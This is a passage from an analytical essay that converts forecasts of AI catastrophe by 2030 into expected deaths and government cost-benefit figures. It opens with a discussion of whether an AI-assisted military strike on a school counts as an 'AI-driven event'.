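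Bloomberg also reported that Maven, an AI system the US military uses to help select targets, had recommended the school site. Retired general David Petraeus accepts that AI helped with targeting but believes a person made the final decision. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude model at the time. Anthropic's chief executive said he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026).

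The two governments first disagreed about who carried out the strike. Erfan writes that President Trump publicly blamed Iran. Iran's state broadcaster PressTV later highlighted the investigators' account in *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026), which reports that American officials knew within hours that their own military was responsible.

The LEAP question, as FRI summarises it, requires an "AI-driven event". The strike qualifies on Bloomberg's account if AI only has to contribute, but it doesn't qualify on Petraeus's account if AI has to make the decision. Many panellists expected AI-assisted military systems to cause the event. This favours the broader reading, where AI only has to contribute, because a person normally approves what such a system recommends.

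FRI's 2023 follow-up used a stricter rule, which excluded violence that could have happened without AI. Whether Minab counts under that rule depends on what human analysts would have done. Erfan writes that the military relied on AI for work that used to take analysts hours. Minab would count if those hours of checking would have revealed the school, but not if the intelligence and images were so out of date that a careful analyst would have made the same mistake, because AI would then have passed on an error that people had already made.

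The strike came almost three months before the LEAP survey opened, so it presumably can't count as the future event that panellists were forecasting. But it should affect their estimate of how often such events happen. Their forecasts imply a risk of 4% to 5% a year, or one event every 20 to 25 years. Anyone who thought that AI had just driven a strike that killed 157 people would have had reason to give a higher figure. Most panellists probably had a stricter standard in mind or didn't connect the strike with AI. Bloomberg's findings appeared only in September, though Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, had already linked the strike with AI in March.

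The choice of standard will matter more as AI spreads. Once armies, hospitals and power companies use AI in most of their work, it will have contributed to most disasters that kill 50 people. On the broad reading, even the superforecasters' 70% will then look too low. On the stricter reading, somebody will have to judge after each disaster what people would have done without AI. If the Pentagon published its findings, they could establish what Maven recommended and who checked it, but somebody would still have to judge what people would have done without it.

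## How much harm these forecasts imply before transformative AI

Expected deaths are the number of people an event would kill multiplied by the probability that it happens. An AI catastrophe, by definition, kills at least a tenth of humanity, which was about 800 million people in 2022 and 830 million in 2026, so each forecast implies a minimum number of expected deaths. The table gives these minimums for the median forecasts from the XPT and from LEAP's experts. One figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which reports the LEAP experts' median without any assumption about the speed of progress. That median was 0.3% by 2030, near the bottom of the 0.29% to 0.74% range implied by the scenario forecasts.

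| | Risk by the end of 2030 | Expected deaths | Per year | Per year in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 80,000 | 10,000 | 400 |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 2.8 million | 350,000 | 14,000 |
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 660,000 | 150,000 | 6,000 |
| LEAP experts, overall | 0.3% | 2.5 million | 550,000 | 22,000 |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1% | 8.3 million | 1.8 million | 73,000 |

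The yearly figures divide the 2022 forecasts by eight years and the 2026 forecasts by four and a half. The last column assumes that the 330 million Americans face the same risk as everyone else. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, put US road deaths at about 41,000 a year. The superforecasters' median implies about 1% as many American deaths a year from AI catastrophe, and the AI experts' median implies about a third as many. The 2026 experts' overall figure implies about half as many deaths as on the roads, and their figure for rapid progress implies nearly twice as many.

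Road deaths are roughly the same every year, whereas an AI catastrophe will most likely kill nobody by 2030 but might kill hundreds of millions. The comparison is useful for deciding how much prevention is worth, but not for predicting how many people will die in a particular year.

### How far the true figure lies above the minimum

An unofficial post by someone who had worked on the XPT's data, *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth*, makes the same calculation with projected populations. For the superforecasters' forecast of AI catastrophe, it gives 90,000 expected deaths by 2030, 7.1 million by 2050 and 22 million by 2100. The last figure is too low, because extinction is one kind of catastrophe and the post gives 39.3 million expected deaths by 2100 from extinction alone. The error arises because the post counts every catastrophe as killing exactly a tenth of humanity.

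A better minimum counts everyone as dead if humanity goes extinct and a tenth of humanity as dead in any other catastrophe. For the superforecasters by 2100, this gives 39.3 million expected deaths from extinction and about 18 million from other catastrophes, or 57 million in total. Their minimum for 2030 rises only from 80,000 to 87,000, because they thought extinction by then almost impossible. The AI experts gave extinction by 2030 a 0.02% chance, which adds 1.6 million expected deaths to the 2.6 million from their 0.33% chance of a lesser catastrophe. Their minimum is therefore about 4.2 million instead of 2.8 million, and the ratio of their minimum to the superforecasters' grows from 35 to almost 50.

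Catastrophes short of extinction could also kill far more than a tenth of humanity. If they killed a quarter of people on average, the superforecasters' figure for 2030 would be about 200,000 expected deaths.

### Small disasters

LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage by 2031 at roughly 16%. If such an event killed exactly 50 people, the expected number of deaths would be eight. Most of these events might be much worse than that, but the average death toll would have to be 500,000 to match the 80,000 expected deaths implied by the superforecasters' median for catastrophe, and nearly 16 million to match the 2.5 million implied by the 2026 experts' overall median.

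Disasters just below the catastrophe threshold matter more. Together, the forecasts for small disasters and catastrophes by 2050 suggest that each tenfold increase in the death toll roughly halves the expected number of events. If that pattern holds, disasters too small to count as catastrophes would add about 40% to the minimum expected deaths. Nearly all of that would come from events that kill tens or hundreds of millions of people, which FRI didn't ask about.

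Small disasters are much more likely to account for most of the expected financial loss. A 16% chance of $100 billion in damage is an expected loss of $16 billion, assuming the event reaches the damage threshold and not only the death threshold. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID cost the United States $16 trillion. If an AI catastrophe cost the whole world only that much, the expected loss by 2030 would be $1.6 billion on the superforecasters' median, $13 billion on the 2026 experts' figure for slow progress and $160 billion on their figure for rapid progress. The small disaster therefore has the larger expected loss only if catastrophe is very unlikely. A catastrophe would also cost far more than COVID did, and at ten times the cost, its expected loss would equal the small disaster's $16 billion even on the superforecasters' median.

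Ordinary crime costs more than one $100 billion disaster would, and its losses are more certain. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median LEAP expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028 if AI progress is slow. With rapid progress, the forecasts were $31 billion and $50 billion, and the gap kept widening up to 2031. If losses change linearly between the forecast years, rapid progress adds about $70 billion of reported losses in the United States alone from 2026 to 2030.

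### The effect of using medians

All these figures rest on medians, which can greatly understate expected deaths. If nine people put the risk by 2030 at 0.01% and a tenth puts it at 5%, the median is 0.01% and the mean is 0.51%. For a catastrophe that would kill 800 million people, the median implies 80,000 expected deaths and the mean about 4.1 million.

If all ten are equally credible, the mean is the right figure for estimating expected deaths, because averaging their probabilities gives the same result as working out expected deaths for each person and averaging those.

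One superforecaster in the XPT initially gave a 21.9% chance of extinction by 2030. In an average of the group's answers, that forecast alone adds about 20 million expected deaths, 250 times the number implied by the group's median for catastrophe.

A single careless or mistyped answer could determine a mean calculated from the XPT's individual answers. A geometric mean, which Samotsvety used for its estimate, gives extreme answers less influence. In the example with ten people, it is about 0.019%, or 150,000 expected deaths. Dropping the highest and lowest answers brings the mean back to 0.01%. The same ten answers can therefore imply 80,000, 150,000 or 4.1 million expected deaths, and the choice of method depends mostly on whether the worried person knows something the others don't.

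This problem is worst where the median is lowest. A mean can easily be fifty times a median of 0.01%, but it can't be fifty times a median of 1% unless nearly half the group is certain of disaster. The medians may therefore exaggerate how much the speed of progress affects expected deaths. Suppose nine experts in ten give the median answers of 0.08% for slow progress and 1% for rapid progress, while the tenth gives 5% and 20%. The means are then 0.57% and 2.9%, so rapid progress multiplies expected deaths by about five, rather than the roughly twelve implied by the medians.

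### Before and after transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy or society on the scale of the industrial revolution. A catastrophe by 2030 can come either before such AI exists or after it, so the risk divides into two parts:

P(catastrophe by 2030) = P(catastrophe by 2030, before transformative AI) + P(catastrophe by 2030, after transformative AI)

The superforecasters of 2022 gave AGI by 2030 only a 1% chance, so they expected almost the whole period to pass without transformative AI. Even so, their 0.01% risk of catastrophe could come entirely from AGI, if AGI that arrived by 2030 had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe by then. If that chance was 0.5%, half of the risk would come before AGI and half after it. The expected deaths before transformative AI could therefore be anywhere between almost zero and 80,000, assuming a catastrophe of the minimum size. The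 AI experts gave AGI a 9% chance, and it is just as uncertain how many of their 2.8 million expected deaths would come before it.

Whether a catastrophe counts as harm before transformative AI also depends on how the term is defined. In its survey after the XPT, FRI defined transformative AI by its effect on growth, as a world economy that in some year is more than 15% larger than in any earlier year. An AI far more capable than any person could kill a tenth of humanity before companies had used it enough to produce such growth. Those deaths would count as harm before transformative AI under FRI's definition, but as harm after it under a definition based on what AI can do.

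The choice of definition seems to have affected the experts' answers. They put extinction by 2100 at 6% when told to assume AGI by 2070. When told to assume the growth definition instead, they put it at 3%, according to Hadshar, while the superforecasters answered 1% both times. Perhaps the experts reasoned that such growth would mean people had made AI safe enough to use widely. This is only a plausible guess, since just 23 experts answered and the question didn't require AI to be the cause of extinction.

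LEAP's scenarios are easier to classify if transformative AI is defined by its abilities. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work by the end of 2030, so it is transformative by then. Some of the 1% risk would fall before AI became that powerful, but probably most of it would not. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers, so all of the 0.08% risk comes before transformative AI. The nearest available estimate of harm before transformative AI is therefore 0.08%, or 660,000 expected deaths.

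The experts' overall figure of 0.3% allows a rough check of the 0.08% figure. In 2025, LEAP's experts gave rapid progress a 23% chance, though they were answering a slightly different question. At that probability, rapid progress contributes 0.23 percentage points and leaves 0.07 for slow and moderate progress. At the 14% chance economists gave, it contributes 0.14 points and leaves 0.16. If we count slow and moderate progress as futures without transformative AI by 2030, the early risk is between 0.07% and 0.16%, or about 600,000 to 1.3 million expected deaths. Medians needn't add up in this way, and part of the risk with rapid progress also comes early, but 0.08% seems about the right size.

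### If transformative AI arrives in 2027

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, expects the period before transformative AI to end very soon. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This means AI so good at research that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best researchers and no AI. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. A superhuman AI researcher might not transform the economy immediately, but AI that could do all office work presumably would.

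The group's main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it has historically, with roughly 80% of the acceleration due to AI. From this, the group calculates that AI has sped up progress 1.7-fold, which is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a fast pace by November was under 4% even in the group's most aggressive model. Several simpler extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028.

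The forecast depends heavily on one report, whose range for the overall speed-up was 1.3 to 3, and the group wrote its update quickly. AI 2027 had predicted somewhat faster progress in 2025 than occurred. But most recent forecasts have underestimated how fast AI would progress, and the 2050 median for AGI in *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* already looks hard to reconcile with how fast AI is improving.

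If transformative AI arrives early, there is less time for harm before it. The next table compares arrival after 2030 with arrival at the end of 2027, counting from the start of December 2026. It uses an annual risk of 0.018% before transformative AI, which LEAP's experts implied for slow progress, and 0.21% afterwards, which they implied for the years after 2030 if progress is rapid.

| | Transformative AI after 2030 | Transformative AI at the end of 2027 |
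|---|---|---|
| Years before it, up to 2030 | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| Risk before it | 0.07% | 0.02% |
| Expected deaths before it | 600,000 | 160,000 |
| Risk after it, up to 2030 | – | 0.63% |
| Total expected deaths by 2030 | 600,000 | 5.4 million |

The early arrival cuts expected deaths before transformative AI by almost three-quarters but raises the total ninefold. The period before transformative AI is 3.8 times shorter, so expected deaths in that period would rise instead if the annual risk were more than 3.8 times as high. That could happen, since a year in which AI is about to surpass every expert differs greatly from a year of slow progress.

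AI models now forecast a risk that rises quickly. A dashboard from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) takes the median answer of four leading models, and in September 2026 it gave AI catastrophe a 0.01% chance within twelve months and 0.47% by the end of 2030. The first twelve months were almost a quarter of that period but accounted for about 2% of the risk. FRI reports that the risk by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 when each model assumed AI progress over the next six months at the fast end of its own forecasts. These models forecast about as well as superforecasters on FRI's benchmark, but the benchmark's questions resolve much sooner and aren't about unprecedented disasters. The models may also have learned from the human forecasts, in which case their answers aren't independent evidence.

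### What prevention is worth to a government

Governments put a price on small reductions in the risk of death when they decide on road safety or pollution rules. They estimate how much people will pay for a slightly lower risk, for instance from the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. This amount is called the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

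Shulman and Thornley apply this method to catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. They start from Toby Ord's estimates that the risk over the next century is 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. Treated as independent, these risks combine to at least 17% over the century, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. On these assumptions, an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car crash.

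They then consider a package of measures against all three dangers, including better vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. If a catastrophe would kill five-ninths of humanity, this reduction would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At the lowest official value of $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. If the benefit arrives only after ten years and is discounted by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive in 2025, so the result doesn't depend on caring about future generations.

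The next table applies the method to AI catastrophe alone, using the XPT's medians and the minimum toll of a tenth of Americans. It shows the most that eliminating all risk of such a catastrophe by 2030 would have been worth to the United States at the end of 2022, if all the deaths came in 2030.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Expected US deaths by 2030 | 3,300 | 115,500 |
| Value at $11.8 million each | $39 billion | $1.36 trillion |
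| Discounted at 3% a year | $31 billion | $1.08 trillion |
| Discounted at 7% a year | $23 billion | $790 billion |

Nobody can remove the entire risk, so the practical question is how much a programme must remove to pay for itself. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion over the decade for AI safety and governance. With a 3% discount rate, a programme of that size would have to prevent a third of the risk by 2030 on the superforecasters' median forecast, which is a lot to ask of any programme. On the AI experts' median, it would have only the modest target of preventing less than 1%. The discount rate matters little compared with the choice of forecast, because even 7% a year reduces the value of benefits eight years away by only about two-fifths.

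Using the superforecasters' forecasts for later dates changes the result. The unofficial post estimates that removing 1% of the AI catastrophe risk they forecast for the period to 2050 would be worth $8.4 billion to the United States, valuing each life at $7 million and using a 3% discount rate. The author hadn't checked the workings, but the sum follows from those inputs. A $10 billion programme would need to prevent only about 1.2% of the risk to break even. Even if one accepts these sceptical forecasts, the case for spending is strong if the benefits last until mid-century, but weak if they end in 2030.

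In the post, the same 1% reduction by 2100 is worth only $5.9 billion, even though the risk by 2100 includes all the risk by 2050. The figure is lower because the calculation discounts every death as if it came in the final year. Dividing the risk into periods and discounting each separately would remove the anomaly.

### Objections to the calculation

The assumption of constant risk is doubtful for AI. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that the most dangerous period for AI may be more than a decade away, though they think society will also be better prepared by then. Spreading the XPT superforecasters' total risk evenly across the century would, by their own medians, overstate the annual risk up to 2030 about twentyfold. Their median for the total risk from AI by 2030 was a tenth of the 0.1 percentage points that the $400 billion package is supposed to remove. If they are right, nearly all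 of the package's benefit before 2031 would have to come from preventing wars and pandemics.

It is even harder to know how much risk any programme removes. Shulman and Thornley defend their 0.1 points by imagining many versions of the world that fit the present evidence, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. This makes their judgement clear but isn't evidence for it. Hadshar notes that if the danger from AI can't be reduced, its size makes no difference to what anybody should spend. Calculating how much risk a programme must remove to pay for itself, as for the $10 billion above, at least makes the assumption explicit.

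Programmes can also overlap, so adding up their separate benefits would overstate what they achieve together. In one of Shulman and Thornley's examples, a pathogen has a 10% chance of escaping and, if it escapes, a 10% chance of causing disaster, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the chance of escape, and early detection would halve the chance that an escape causes disaster. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but once one is in place, the other removes only a quarter of a point.

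The costs of preventing several catastrophes also affect one another. Martin and Pindyck (2017), in *Death and Destruction*, describe a society that faces five possible catastrophes, each worth averting by itself, but that may be right to avert only three. Prevention takes a permanent share of people's consumption, and people who have already paid for several programmes feel each further payment more. Their later paper, *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, extends the analysis to events that kill people and finds that averting major pandemics could be worth 10% or more of annual consumption. Several programmes on that scale would compete with one another, but a $10 billion programme, which costs each American about $3 a year for a decade, is too small to cause this problem.

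A value per life derived from wages and bicycle helmet purchases may also be wrong for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. The risk to each person is of a familiar size, about one in 100,000 over eight years on the superforecasters' median and one in 2,900 on the AI experts'. But unlike a car crash, an event that killed 33 million Americans at once would wreck the economy and the institutions that survivors depend on, so counting only the deaths probably understates the loss. Shulman and Thornley add that some agencies recommend a higher value for deaths from cancer than for accidental deaths, because cancer deaths are more unpleasant. They suggest the same for deaths from engineered disease or nuclear winter. The calculation also leaves out deaths in other countries and smaller disasters that the same programmes might prevent.

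Charitable donors use a stricter test. A reader of the unofficial post pointed out that a charity distributing malaria nets can save a life for about $5,000, less than a thousandth of the official American value. At $5,000 a life, eliminating the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 would be worth $400 million worldwide using the superforecasters' median forecast and $14 billion using the AI experts'. A programme can therefore be good value for the US government, which spends far more than $5,000 to save an American life, but a poor use of a donor's money.

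Those who care most about the distant future object that counting only present people omits most of what extinction would destroy. Shulman and Thornley reply that a government acting on that concern would impose costs its voters wouldn't accept. They also argue that the cheapest measures, which ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies, would achieve most of the possible reduction in risk. They would let governments spend what citizens are willing to give on projects that mainly help later generations, such as refuges where survivors could rebuild. At $5 per American, that would be $1.65 billion a year.

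The method is much harder to apply to proposals to slow AI down. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and most of the harm from that would come from delaying benefits, including medical treatments. If a delay postponed a treatment that would have saved 10,000 Americans, those deaths would exceed the superforecasters' 3,300 expected deaths by 2030 but be less than a tenth of the AI experts' 115,500.
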